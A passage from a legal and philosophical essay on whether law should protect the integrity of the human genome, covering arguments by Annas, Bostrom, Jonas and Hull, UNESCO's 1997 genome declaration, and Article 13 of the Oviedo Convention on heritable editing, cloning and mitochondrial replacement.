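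The second step is the least likely. Annas and colleagues took it partly from Lee Silver, a biologist who predicted that competitive parents would eventually split humanity into a "GenRich" class and "naturals". Such a split would require the two groups to stop having children together for a very long time. Bostrom instead expects a continuum of people modified to different degrees and in different ways, overlapping with the unmodified. He adds that the tallest ninety per cent of a population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help to explain why they don't.

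The historical evidence for the third step is stronger, though it supports a slightly different conclusion. In all of Annas's examples, killers and victims belonged to the same species, and the killers invented a biological difference between them. Belonging to one species did not prevent these genocides, so preserving it would not prevent future ones. Annas could answer that if people kill over imaginary differences, real ones would make genocide more likely. That is plausible, particularly if the enhanced were also rich and held political power.

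Even so, the people who did the enslaving or killing would be at fault. A state does not forbid a persecuted minority to have children on the grounds that bigots may attack them, and it would be strange to make an edited child's birth an offence because of how others might treat her. IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, from a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, accuses Annas and his co-authors of "human-racism" for resting rights on species membership, which they called "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights". The label is unhelpful, but the objection is serious. People who believed that rights depend on species membership would have a ready excuse for denying them to anyone they placed outside the species, which is the danger the treaty is supposed to prevent.

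Defenders of a ban can reply that criminal law often restricts acts that are dangerous only because of what other people may do later, such as selling explosives without a licence, and that it does so without excusing the bomber. But explosives are obviously dangerous, whereas one couple who correct a gene add almost nothing to the chance of a war between species. The argument from genocide is therefore a much better reason to stop a large programme that would create a separate and privileged population than to imprison a doctor for a single birth.

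Fenton finds a contradiction in the demand for a worldwide decision. She argues that Annas and Fukuyama believe altering the species is wrong in itself, yet leave the question to a vote, which cannot make a wrong act right. They also seem not to have considered what would follow if the world voted for enhancement. Her criticism works against anyone who thinks alteration is wrong in itself but would let a vote decide it. It does not refute the fourth step, which concerns authority, because an act can be wrong when a few people impose its risks on everyone else without their consent, and in that case getting their consent would remove the wrong.

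The practical difficulties are greater. Annas and colleagues name the United Nations as the only current candidate to make the decision. But the UN represents governments, many of them unelected, and future generations cannot vote anywhere. It is also unclear which changes would need a vote. Correcting one embryo does not alter the human species in any ordinary sense, and correcting a thousand probably does not either.

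Bostrom nevertheless accepts something close to the fourth step in an extreme case. He says that anyone who wants to create, or become, a being so capable that it could take over the planet, possibly a superintelligent machine, would have to ensure that the being was humane. He adds that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence was safer than the alternative. So the principle that nobody may gamble with everyone's future on their own authority has support from both sides of the debate, though they disagree about which acts are dangerous enough for it to apply.

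### The duty that humanity should exist

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas asked why it would be wrong to let humanity end. Immanuel Kant had taught that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) observed that this test concerns logical consistency, and that the thought of humanity one day ending contains no contradiction. He concluded that ethics needed a new principle, because modern technology had given people power over the future of the whole species and its environment. He regarded the survival of the species as "more than a prudential duty of its present members".

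Jonas based the duty not to end humanity on responsibility itself rather than on the rights of future people, since people who do not exist have no right to be born. His first premise, as Philosophy World Democracy summarises it, is that those who bear responsibility must make sure that others can bear it after them. The second is that humans now have the power to prevent this. They must therefore not use that power to end humanity. His model was a helpless baby. Any adult who sees the baby's need has a duty to respond, even before hearing an argument for it.

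The comparison with a baby is moving but imperfect, because the baby exists and will suffer if nobody helps. If everybody freely decided to have no more children, it would be hard to name anyone they had wronged. A reader who does not share Jonas's view that responsibility must continue has no strong reason to accept a duty in that case. Legislators rarely need to settle this question, because almost any realistic path to extinction would involve killing people or destroying their control over their own future, and those acts wrong people alive at the time.

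Whether Jonas's duty also forbids changing humanity depends on what has to continue. If the duty requires only that beings who can take responsibility continue to exist, modified descendants with that capacity would satisfy it, and they might take responsibility better than their ancestors did. On this reading, the duty would forbid extinction and replacement by beings or machines incapable of responsibility, but it would permit a great deal of genetic change.

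Jonas wanted more than this. He reworded Kant's principle to require that our actions be compatible with the permanence of *genuine* human life, and he offered a "heuristics of fear" to help people decide what is genuine. As Goldin explains it, people imagine a future in which technology has altered their descendants, and if they recoil, they learn of something they value and might lose. An artificial heart passes this test easily, but Goldin says that a brain connected wirelessly to other brains or to an AI does not, because we would no longer see its owner as one of our kind.

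This method is less open to prejudice than Kass's, since the fear concerns imaginary beings rather than real people. But Goldin sees no reason to trust our feelings about distant technology, which may be only a dislike of the unfamiliar. In his later work, Agar tried to set a limit without relying on fear. He opposed "radical" enhancement, which would take people so far beyond present abilities that they would no longer value what they had valued before. Goldin replies that religious conversion and growing up can have the same effect. Both attempts to define "genuine" human life therefore have the same problem as Fukuyama's Factor X.

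Jonas also feared that genetic planning would subject the living to the dead, because later generations would have to live with choices made by people they could no longer challenge. Bostrom answers that descendants with better technology could undo whatever they disliked. That may be true of changes to height or memory, but it is less reassuring if the change affects what people want, because people designed to be content would not try to reverse it. Jonas's caution is justified here, since a change that might remove the ability or the wish to correct mistakes is much closer to ending the species than one people remain free to reconsider.

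He objected to cloning for a different reason. In a passage that Annas and colleagues quote, he argued that a clone knows too much about herself, and others know too much about her, for her to become herself spontaneously. He therefore defended a "right to ignorance" and called depriving someone of it a crime "that must not be committed even once". Like Habermas's argument, this is a claim about the clone's freedom, and its validity does not depend on whether the species is in danger.

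### Genomes without an essence

Taken most literally, genetic integrity means that the human genome has a proper state that the law should preserve. None of these writers gives this idea much support, and it has even less support in biology. An atom is gold if it has 79 protons, and no other atom has that number. In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species have no essence of this kind. Evolution works on variation, so a trait that every human shares today may be absent in some humans later, and a trait that is now unique to humans may appear in other species. Hull thought it unwise to rest human rights on facts that could prove temporary.

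He treats a species as a lineage, rather like a family that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. An organism belongs to it by descent, whatever its traits. Goldin accepts that species have no sharp genetic boundaries, either over time or among those alive now.

The new mutations that Bioy mentions are changes that a child does not inherit from either parent. David Porubsky and colleagues, who sequenced the genomes of four generations of one family, estimated in 2025 that a child has between 98 and 206 of them. About 75 of these alter a single letter of DNA. If a doctor corrects one letter in an embryo and the procedure works perfectly, the child will still have many more changes from chance than from the doctor. The correction may even make her genome more typical, since it replaces a rare harmful variant with the version most people have.

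Editing can still be harmful despite these numbers. One change in an important gene can do more damage than a hundred elsewhere, and a clinic could copy the same mistake into thousands of children. But the numbers do show that nobody can define integrity as an unchanged sequence, because no generation has ever passed one on. A drafter could instead say that the law protects typical human traits, which exist even if no trait is universal. Buchanan's objection would then apply again, because some typical traits are bad and the drafter would have to explain which ones deserve protection.

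Integrity could also mean a process, in which case the law protects the chance combination of two parents' genes, whatever the result. This reading fits the French text reasonably well, because Article 16-4 concerns changes made to modify descendants, and mutation has no aim. However, chance has no obvious value of its own. In Habermas's argument, it matters because it keeps other people from designing a child, so the interest at stake is the child's freedom and equality.

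Despite Hull's criticism, common descent still describes who belongs to the species, but it gives the law little to protect. Edited children and clones descend from humans as fully as anyone else does. Only beings without human ancestors, such as AI systems, would fall outside the lineage.

### Equality and continued existence

Equality and the continued existence of humanity withstand these criticisms better than the other interests a law might protect, although each supports less than its defenders hoped. Equality justifies action against hereditary classes and against genetic designs that put the makers' plans ahead of the child's interests. Continued existence justifies strict control of anything that could end humanity or leave it unable to correct its course. Neither justifies banning changes to DNA simply because it is human DNA.

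A harder case than correcting one gene helps distinguish the interests. Suppose a company offers to give embryos an artificial chromosome whose genes protect against most infections, and five thousand wealthy families accept. The children are healthy and intelligent, but they can have children only with others who have the extra chromosome, so some biologists would call them a new species.

The company has changed the children's sequence far more than a simple correction would, but that alone is a poor reason to punish anyone. The children still share common human descent. Humanity's existence is not in danger, since the children can take responsibility for themselves and others, and everybody else is unaffected. It would be in danger if most of the world adopted the same chromosome and that chromosome turned out to have a fatal flaw.

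The strongest objection concerns equality. The parents could reasonably assume that a child would consent to protection from disease, but not to the permanent limit on whom she could have children with, which they accepted for her in return. The company has also created a wealthy hereditary group whose members can have children only with one another, which makes Annas's fears more realistic here than in the case of a single couple. A legislator would have good reason to prohibit the programme, and the law could name both effects, a serious inherited restriction that the child has not accepted and the deliberate creation of a separate reproductive class. The same law would not apply to the couple who corrected a disease gene. Children already born would have committed no offence and would be entitled to the same legal protection as everyone else.

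## Protecting the genome by declaration: UNESCO's 1997 text

Governments can agree on a declaration more easily than on a treaty, because states don't have to ratify it. UNESCO's General Conference unanimously adopted its declaration on the human genome on 11 November 1997, and UNESCO calls it the first universal instrument in biology. Most of its 25 articles concern consent, confidentiality, the conduct of research and cooperation between states. Only a few bear on whether humankind has an interest of its own in the genome.

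### What the main articles require

Article 1 describes the genome as the basis of the human family's unity and, symbolically, as the heritage of humanity. It doesn't require or prohibit any conduct, so a scientist who edits an embryo may go against the spirit of the article without breaking any rule in it.

Article 3 makes it even harder to find a duty of preservation in Article 1. It describes a genome that "by its nature evolves" and "is subject to mutations", and whose potential depends on each person's health, living conditions, nutrition and education. The drafters thus rejected the ideas that the genome has a permanent form and that genes settle how a life will go. UNESCO (1995) had already conceded, in an explanatory note to an early outline, that the genome could not be called inviolable because it is always changing.

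Article 10 puts the rights and dignity of individuals and groups above research, but it does not mention humankind. It therefore does not support the argument that an edit wrongs the species even though it wrongs no person or group. The opening section raised this difficulty with the example of a healthy daughter whose parents had a disease gene corrected.

Article 11 comes closest to a prohibition because it rules out reproductive cloning. But it does not define cloning, and since it names only the reproductive kind, each state can decide whether scientists may clone embryos for research.

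States were much more cautious about taking a position on germline editing. Under Article 24, the International Bioethics Committee, UNESCO's expert advisory body, is to help identify practices that "could be contrary to human dignity", with germline interventions as the example. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, claims on its page *Human Rights* that the declaration rejects altering the genomes of future generations. This overstates Article 24, which refers the question to the committee without answering it.

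### How "common heritage" became symbolic

The idea of the genome as a heritage owed much to a dispute over gene patents. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health applied for 337 patents on gene fragments that one of its scientists, Craig Venter, had sequenced. Kabata and Thaldar (2023) describe the reaction in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Foreign partners in the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence a complete human genome, thought the applications contradicted the project's purpose. France's national ethics committee declared that nobody could monopolise the information in the genome because it belonged to the common heritage of humanity.

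In *The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, Federico Mayor (2003) recalls that, as UNESCO's director-general, he held a public session with the biologist François Gros in October 1992 to support the free release of gene sequences. He then set up the International Bioethics Committee to draft a declaration. He gives much of the credit for the legal work to Noëlle Lenoir, a member of France's Conseil constitutionnel.

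The committee's first versions went much further than the final text. The outline of March 1995 proclaimed the genome "the common heritage of humanity" and justified protecting it by the dignity of each person and the integrity of the species, which it called "a value in itself". The French Civil Code had similarly protected the integrity of the species since 1994.

The species clause disappeared before the reference to common heritage did. In March 1996, UNESCO's *Preliminary Draft of a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome* still contained the clause, but oddly treated protecting individuals as a way to safeguard the species. The French judge Christian Byk saw a potential conflict, because a text that protects people for the sake of the species might one day put the species ahead of them. The committee removed the clause in a version dated 20 December 1996, which appeared as UNESCO's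 *Revised Preliminary Draft of A Universal Declaration On The Human Genome* (1997). That draft still called the genome "common heritage of humanity" and mentioned neither cloning nor germline interventions.

Government experts then replaced "common heritage" with heritage "in a symbolic sense". Kabata and Thaldar take their explanation from Bartha Knoppers, a Canadian lawyer who served on the bioethics committee. Developing countries feared that the doctrine would let international companies appropriate the genome. Developed countries disliked its communal side, worried about their sovereignty and preferred to protect the genome at the individual level. This is one participant's account at second hand, but it fits the final wording, which reassured both groups because it committed them to nothing.

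The articles on cloning and germline interventions also date from these last months. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland had announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which probably explains why the wording on cloning is firmer.

Kabata and Thaldar nevertheless conclude that the declaration gives the genome the status of common heritage. That is difficult to reconcile with their own account of the drafting. Governments removed the phrase from the draft, so a court or an official interpreting Article 1 should not read it back in.

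### What the seabed doctrine would have required

Common heritage is a legal doctrine with definite consequences, which is why governments argued about it. Buttigieg's *The Common Heritage of Mankind* traces it to a 1967 speech in which Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed applying it to the deep seabed. A 1979 agreement extended it to the Moon, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea applied it to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Kabata and Thaldar list six elements of the doctrine on which lawyers broadly agree, and the 1997 declaration matches them only in part.

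| Element | Deep seabed | Human genome in the 1997 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| No appropriation | No state or company may claim the area as its own | Article 4 bars financial gain from the genome "in its natural state" |
| Rights belong to humankind | An international authority acts on humankind's behalf | Each person consents to or refuses interventions on their own genome (Article 5) |
| Shared benefits | States share benefits, but largely on market terms | Benefits should reach everyone, including developing countries (Articles 12 and 19), with no system for sharing them |
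| Common management | The same authority controls mining | None; the bioethics committee gives advice |
| Peaceful use | Required | States "should seek to ensure" it (Article 15) |
| Protection of the environment | Required | No equivalent, and Article 3 accepts that the genome changes |

The ban on appropriation carries over best, provided that "the genome" means a shared body of knowledge. Kabata and Thaldar distinguish a person's genome from the reference sequence, the composite map that the Human Genome Project assembled from several anonymous donors. In 1996 the large sequencing centres agreed in Bermuda to make their data freely available, and any number of people can use the map without using it up. A newer project published a draft reference in 2023 based on 47 people from diverse backgrounds. A person's own genome is different because their rights to privacy, integrity and identity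 come before any claim by humanity.

This distinction is sound, but it makes the doctrine almost useless against heritable editing. An embryo's genome counts as an individual genome, so a clinic that edits it leaves the reference sequence unchanged.

The doctrine may not even achieve its original purpose of stopping gene patents. Ossorio (2007), in *The human genome as common heritage*, finds two legal traditions behind the phrase "common heritage". One covers places outside any state's territory, such as the seabed and the Moon, and the other covers heritage inside a state that the rest of the world also wants to preserve, such as historic monuments. She argues that either tradition would allow patents on human genes. For a limited time, a patent lets its holder stop others from exploiting an invention, but it does not give the holder ownership of anyone's body or ancestry. Article 4 has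 a similar gap, because a company can argue that a gene it has isolated or altered is no longer in its natural state.

Queloz (2016), in *The Double Nature of DNA*, suggests replacing shared property with trusteeship. People would hold the information in the genome in trust, with duties to preserve it and keep it accessible. Trusteeship suits an evolving genome better, since information can survive changes to the DNA that carried it. But it would not justify a ban on editing either. If a family replaces a faulty gene, the old sequence still survives in a good database and in other people.

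Common management would make the greatest difference to editing. An international body like the seabed authority might decide which inherited changes to the genome to allow, much as Annas and his colleagues wanted. *Potential International Approaches to Ownership/Control of Human Genetic Resources* supports a more modest version, in which an international body would set standards for research, for example to protect participants' confidentiality and consent. Such standards are plausible for laboratories that share samples, but deciding which children couples may have is a different kind of power, and it is hard to see why a doctrine invented for mining should grant it.

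It is also unclear who would speak for humankind. In a note, Ossorio points out that a system of one vote per country lets governments vote for their own interests but may leave out minorities within their borders. She asks how American Indian tribes, which have some sovereignty within the United States, would be represented. Future generations, who cannot vote anywhere, would be represented even less well.

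### What a declaration can do

In *A Map to a New Treasure Island*, a commentary on the December 1996 draft, Byk (2000) sets out the advantages of a non-binding text. Governments can support a declaration knowing that nobody will force them to carry it out. States moving slowly towards its principles can join the others at once. A government that refuses to join harms itself more than it harms the declaration. A treaty's rules, by contrast, mainly concern the states that ratify it.

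Byk also saw a drawback in the drafters' approach. They had called the genome a heritage without choosing how to protect it, relying instead on states to act and on individuals to assert their own rights. This leaves no one to act for the species or its future members. UNESCO's separate 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations did not solve this, because it is not binding either. Byk feared that the genome declaration would become "a flag for principles" with little practical use.

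The declaration gained political weight when the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 9 December 1998, on France's initiative and with the unanimous support of 186 countries, according to Mayor. UNESCO had already urged its members to pass legislation where necessary, and in 1999 it endorsed guidelines for putting the declaration's principles into practice. Even after the UN endorsement, UNESCO still described the declaration as having "no binding force".

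UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics recalls the 1997 text and its endorsement by the General Assembly, and the UN's declaration on human cloning of the same year cites Article 11. These references show that governments still accept the principles, but they create no legal duty because the later declarations are also non-binding.

UNESCO's emphasis has also moved away from the species. *The interplay of ethics and genetic technologies in balancing the social valuation* (Gaydarska, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) compares its declarations of 1997, 2003 and 2005. In 1997 states presented the genome as a single heritage. The 2003 declaration on genetic data concerns the consent and privacy of identifiable people, and the 2005 declaration adds vulnerable groups and social inequality. This shift suits the problems that laboratories and hospitals usually have, such as leaked data and unequal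 access to treatment, but it makes it harder to argue that a collective interest in the genome has been growing stronger in international law.

The bioethics committee returned to the idea of the genome as the heritage of humanity in a 2015 report, written as new techniques were making it easier to edit human embryos. It recommended that states agree to a moratorium on editing the human germline, at least until the procedures were proven safe and effective as treatments. The committee also worried that inherited changes would endanger the equal dignity of all human beings and revive eugenics.

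The concern for equality could justify a longer ban, at least on enhancement, even after the technique became safe. Article 24 had asked the committee for this kind of advice, but states were free to ignore the report. As Gaydarska and colleagues note, UNESCO cannot enforce its declarations and depends on the goodwill of its members.

### Could one state use Article 1 against another?

Suppose a country licenses clinics to correct disease genes in embryos, and the first children are healthy. A neighbouring government that bans the practice accuses the country of damaging the heritage of humanity. It wants an international court to order the clinics to stop, and it relies on Article 1 of the UNESCO declaration.

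The claim fails because Article 1 is not part of a treaty, imposes no duty, and describes the heritage as symbolic. Even if the court applied the full common-heritage doctrine, the neighbour would still have to show that the licensing state had appropriated something, and letting doctors treat an embryo with its parents' consent does not give the state ownership of anyone's genes.

The neighbour would do better to argue from custom. A rule can bind states without a treaty if they generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. In the 2020 survey described in the opening section, most countries prohibited pregnancies with genetically modified embryos and none explicitly permitted them. The neighbour could add that states adopted the declaration unanimously. This is reasonable evidence of what states do, but much weaker evidence of what they believe international law requires.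 Governments may ban editing because it is unsafe or unpopular at home. In adopting the declaration, they accepted what UNESCO's introduction calls a "moral commitment" and left the status of germline interventions open.

The licensing state could also quote the declaration in its own defence. Article 12 directs applied research towards relieving suffering, and Article 17 encourages states to help prevent and treat genetic disease. Kabata and Thaldar propose basing the regulation of genomic research on the right to benefit from scientific progress, which is in a binding UN treaty, the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. They are mainly concerned with data sharing, but parents who want treatment could invoke the same right. The right would not entitle them to an unsafe procedure, but it would make the neighbour's appeal to a symbol look even weaker.

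The neighbouring state might not have to prove that the gene-edited births had harmed it. The International Court of Justice allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture, and The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, because every party to those treaties had an interest in seeing them obeyed. But in both cases a treaty imposed the duty, and the states had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

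Outside court, the neighbour could cite the declaration in a diplomatic protest or press UNESCO to seek its bioethics committee's advice. Its position would be somewhat stronger if the clinics were cloning people, because the other state would be licensing a practice that Article 11 expressly rules out. But the neighbour could not obtain a binding order from the declaration alone. For edited births, it would need a treaty that both states had ratified and that prohibited the act, as Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention does.

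## Protecting the genome by treaty: Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It adopted the Oviedo Convention in November 1996, a year before UNESCO's declaration, and opened it for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. Article 13 of the treaty, formally the *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), belongs to a short chapter that also prohibits genetic discrimination and restricts predictive genetic tests to health purposes. A state that ratifies the treaty must make its own law conform to it.

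### The purpose test and the descendants test

Under Article 13, anyone who seeks to modify the human genome must meet two conditions:

1. **Purpose:** the intervention must be preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic.
2. **Descendants:** its aim must not be "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

A gene therapy that cures a girl's blood disease by altering her bone marrow meets both of Article 13's tests, because it has a medical purpose and does not aim to change her descendants' genomes. An injection that gives a healthy athlete stronger muscles fails the purpose test, even though his children would not inherit the change. Editing an embryo to spare a family a fatal disease has a permitted purpose, but it normally fails the descendants test.

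The Council of Europe's bioethics committee defined the three purposes in its *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022). A preventive intervention aims to stop a disease or disorder from occurring, and a diagnostic one aims to identify it. A therapeutic one aims to control its symptoms or to slow, reverse or cure it. Accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, determine what counts as a disease.

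These definitions exclude editing for height or musical talent, but they allow a doctor to give healthy people resistance to infection, because that prevents disease. He Jiankui said he wanted to protect babies from HIV, which is arguably a permitted purpose. The company in the earlier example, which offered to give embryos an artificial chromosome against infections, could also claim to be preventing disease. In both cases, any prohibition would have to come from the descendants test.

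Article 26 lets states restrict many of the treaty's rights for reasons such as public safety or public health, but it does not let them restrict Article 13. States may adopt stricter rules than the treaty's. A state can keep a weaker rule only if that rule is already in its law and it enters a reservation when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* lists the parties' reservations, and none concerns Article 13.

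### What the drafters meant by a danger to the species

Jean Michaud, chairman of the committee that prepared the treaty, drafted the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997). The report describes concerns for the individual, society and the human species. Its commentary on Article 13 warns that misuse of genetics "may endanger not only the individual but the species itself". *Germline engineering and human rights* treats this attention to the species as unusual in an international human rights instrument.

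According to the commentary, the drafters' "ultimate fear" was that someone would deliberately modify the genome to produce individuals or whole groups with required qualities. This fear is much closer to Habermas's worry about designed people than to a belief that the human DNA sequence must stay as it is.

A lawyer can use the passage only with caution, because the report says it is not an authoritative interpretation and Article 13 does not mention the species. Article 2 places the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science, and the drafters wanted judges to interpret every other article in that light. No text settles whether a ban that leaves a child ill for the sake of humankind gets this order wrong. Parents could argue that it does, while a defender of the ban could answer that "society" in Article 2 does not mean the species, which the report treats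 separately.

### Research embryos and cloned children

Article 13 applies to research, but it does not prohibit scientists from editing embryos that won't be used to start a pregnancy. According to the Council of Europe's 2022 clarifications, such work needs approval from an ethics committee or regulator, and the knowledge it produces must be relevant to preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.

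Article 18 requires states that allow research on embryos outside the body to protect them adequately, and it bans creating human embryos for research. Scientists in these states so have to rely on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which have usually begun to divide. Editing them may change some cells and miss others, a fault called mosaicism. Scientists can reduce mosaicism by editing at fertilisation, but that means creating the embryo for the experiment. The ban therefore hinders research that might make heritable editing safer.

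Cloning has its own treaty, which opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly's birth. The Council of Europe's *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998) prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead", a phrase France later used in its Penal Code. The protocol defines genetically identical human beings as those who share "the same nuclear gene set". A clone usually has a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus that comes from the egg donor, so without the word "nuclear" a cloner could have argued that the clone and the original were not identical.

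The protocol does not forbid cloning cells, a technique that the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* accepts. The report leaves the use of embryonic cells to a separate protocol on embryos, which states never adopted. The Netherlands declared when it signed that "human being" means someone who has been born. Under that definition, the protocol would not prohibit cloning embryos in a laboratory.

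The protocol's drafters regarded deliberate cloning as a threat to human identity. They reasoned that chance gives a person more freedom than a genetic make-up someone else has fixed, so everyone has an interest in keeping the composition of their genes "essentially random". *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), an Austrian politician's report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes this reasoning and applies it to heritable editing too. The reasoning fits cloning better, because a cloner fixes the whole nuclear genome, whereas a doctor who corrects one gene leaves almost all of it to chance.

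### The states outside and the means of enforcement

Two-thirds of the Council's members have ratified the main treaty (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2025). Armenia was the most recent to ratify it, and the treaty took effect there on 1 February 2026.

| Position | Members of the Council of Europe |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 31 states, including France, Spain, Switzerland and Türkiye |
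| Signed but not ratified | Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Never signed | Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco, the United Kingdom |

The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and the Holy See helped prepare the treaty and may sign it, but none has. China is not a party either. The cloning protocol has only 24 ratifications, and France has signed but not ratified it, despite its own heavy criminal penalties.

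Germany and Britain stayed out of the convention for nearly opposite reasons. German critics thought it gave too little protection to embryos and to patients who cannot consent. Britain allows scientists to create embryos for research, which Article 18 forbids. A state outside the convention may ban heritable editing under its own law, but it can change that law without breaching the convention.

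Enforcement depends mainly on national authorities. Article 23 requires each party to provide a court procedure that can prevent or stop a breach at short notice. If a clinic announced that it would transfer an edited embryo next week, a judge should be able to stop it. Article 24 entitles anyone who suffers undue damage from an intervention to fair compensation. Article 25 requires "appropriate" sanctions, which, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, should match the seriousness of the offence and its effects on the individual and society. A party may choose prison, a fine or perhaps the loss of a medical licence, so the same offence could bring very different punishments in two ratifying states.

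International supervision is much weaker. The Council's secretary general may ask a state to explain how its law carries out the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on legal questions about the treaty, but not on a case before a court. In 2021 the Court declined to answer the first such request, which concerned involuntary psychiatric treatment, because it considered the questions to be outside its competence. It has given no opinion on Article 13.

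No one can bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights for breach of the Oviedo Convention alone. The applicant must show that the same facts violate the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 Council of Europe members have ratified. The Court refers to the Oviedo Convention in such cases, though Seatzu, in *The Experience of the European Court of Human Rights*, observes that very few scholars have examined its contribution.

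This arrangement serves individuals better than the species, and the Strasbourg court is at present a more promising place to challenge the ban on editing than to enforce it. A healthy edited child would have little to complain about, and nobody can apply to the Court on behalf of humankind. But parents could argue that the ban violates their right to respect for private and family life. In *Costa and Pavan v. Italy* (2012), a couple who both carried cystic fibrosis used that argument to win a case against Italy's ban on embryo testing. The Court found the ban incoherent because Italian law allowed the woman to abort a foetus with the disease. Parents who wanted editing would have a harder case, since a state that has ratified the treaty can reply that Article 13 obliges it to refuse.

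### Why the wording has not changed

The bioethics committee began to re-examine Article 13 in November 2020, after new editing methods had made it a practical matter. The committee considered the science and the ethical issues, decided that the conditions for changing the article "were not met", and chose to clarify its terms instead.

The 2022 clarifications on heritable editing state that nobody may use edited eggs, sperm, embryos or their precursor cells for procreation. The Center for Genetics and Society welcomed this as confirmation of the ban in *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

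The word "such" refers back to an intervention that seeks to modify descendants, and the sentence does not settle whether it is enough for a doctor to deny having that aim. The committee almost certainly meant to exclude all edited embryos from reproduction, but it repeated the treaty's ambiguous condition instead of removing it.

The clarifications also have modest legal status. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee said they could "usefully complement" the explanatory report, which is not itself authoritative, and the Committee of Ministers received them for information. The bioethics committee also includes states that have not ratified the treaty. A judge should take the clarifications seriously as the view of informed government experts, but would struggle to treat them as a binding agreement between the parties.

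The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, took a firmer line in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023). It recommended keeping the ban even if the technique became safe and effective, and called for a "clear and total prohibition" on starting a pregnancy with eggs, sperm, their precursors or embryos whose nuclear DNA has been intentionally edited.

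In his report, Schennach argued that future generations cannot consent to a change that may be impossible to reverse, and that some effects might appear only after several generations. He also doubted that doctors could stop at treatment. If they repair a gene that weakens the lungs, he asked, should they aim for average lungs or the best possible ones? Parents might then feel pressure to accept more changes than they wanted.

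The question about lungs is a good one, and it supports Schennach's case better than the argument from consent, since nobody consents to the genes they inherit by chance either. He is less convincing when he warns that editing "could end up wiping out the human race as we know it". A harmful change in a few families would be a tragedy for them, but it would not spread through eight billion people in the foreseeable future. Schennach himself stresses that few couples need the technique, because most can use embryo testing. This weakens the medical case for editing, but it also means that treating those couples is very unlikely to endanger the species.

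The Council of Europe's member governments replied through its Committee of Ministers in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2024), which created no new obligation. They urged members that had not ratified the treaty to do so, but on the total prohibition they only encouraged states to "take due account" of the Assembly's recommendation.

Nothing since then suggests an early amendment. The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) provides for a review of ratification and national implementation around the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in 2027. It also includes a study of how existing human rights rules apply to gene editing and to embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate embryos. The plan selects the protocols on research and genetic testing and a recommendation on biological materials for re-examination,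 but not Article 13. In June 2026 the committee approved actions to carry out the plan, with no separate item on genome editing, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2026).

### A treatment that reaches the germ cells by accident

Suppose a man with a serious liver disease receives an injection of a gene-editing tool meant to act only on his liver. Some of it reaches his testes and alters the cells that produce sperm. He later has a daughter, who inherits the change.

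The treatment had a therapeutic purpose, which was to repair the man's liver. The doctor did not want to affect his children, so the treatment passes the descendants test too. The Council of Europe's explanatory report expressly allows treatments of the body that have unwanted side effects on the germline. Its examples are radiotherapy and chemotherapy, which may affect a cancer patient's reproductive system.

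Other articles still require the doctor to meet professional standards and tell the patient about the risk. If the treatment is experimental, the risk must not be disproportionate to the possible benefit. The daughter may have a compensation claim if the change harms her. The answer under Article 13 would be different if the doctor had chosen this tool because it would also reach the sperm and remove the disease from the family.

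The daughter's DNA could be identical in both versions. If Article 13 protected the human genome from change, it would be odd to allow one and prohibit the other. The distinction makes better sense if the article is meant to stop people from deliberately choosing the genes of future generations.

### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria are small structures that supply a cell with energy. They have a little DNA of their own, outside the nucleus, and children inherit it from their mothers. Some faults in it cause severe disease.

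Doctors can keep a mother from passing on such a fault by using a donor egg with healthy mitochondria. In maternal spindle transfer, they move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor egg whose nuclear DNA they have removed, and then fertilise it. In pronuclear transfer, they fertilise both eggs first and then move the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor egg, after removing the nuclear DNA already there. The child has nuclear DNA from the parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor. Schennach recounts that Britain became the first country to officially authorise the treatment in 2015. Britain never joined the treaty, so the authorisation does not breach Article 13.

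In a state that has joined the convention, the procedure would pass the purpose test because it is meant to prevent disease. Whether it passes the descendants test depends on whether anyone has modified a genome. Defenders can argue that the doctor rewrites no DNA and only combines two intact sets, and that mitochondria have little to do with the traits people usually associate with inheritance.

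But Article 13 refers to the "genome", without limiting it to the nucleus. The Council of Europe's drafters used "nuclear gene set" when they wanted that limit in the cloning protocol a few months later. The doctor also intends the new combination, and a daughter will pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. The wording therefore better supports the view that Article 13 prohibits the procedure.

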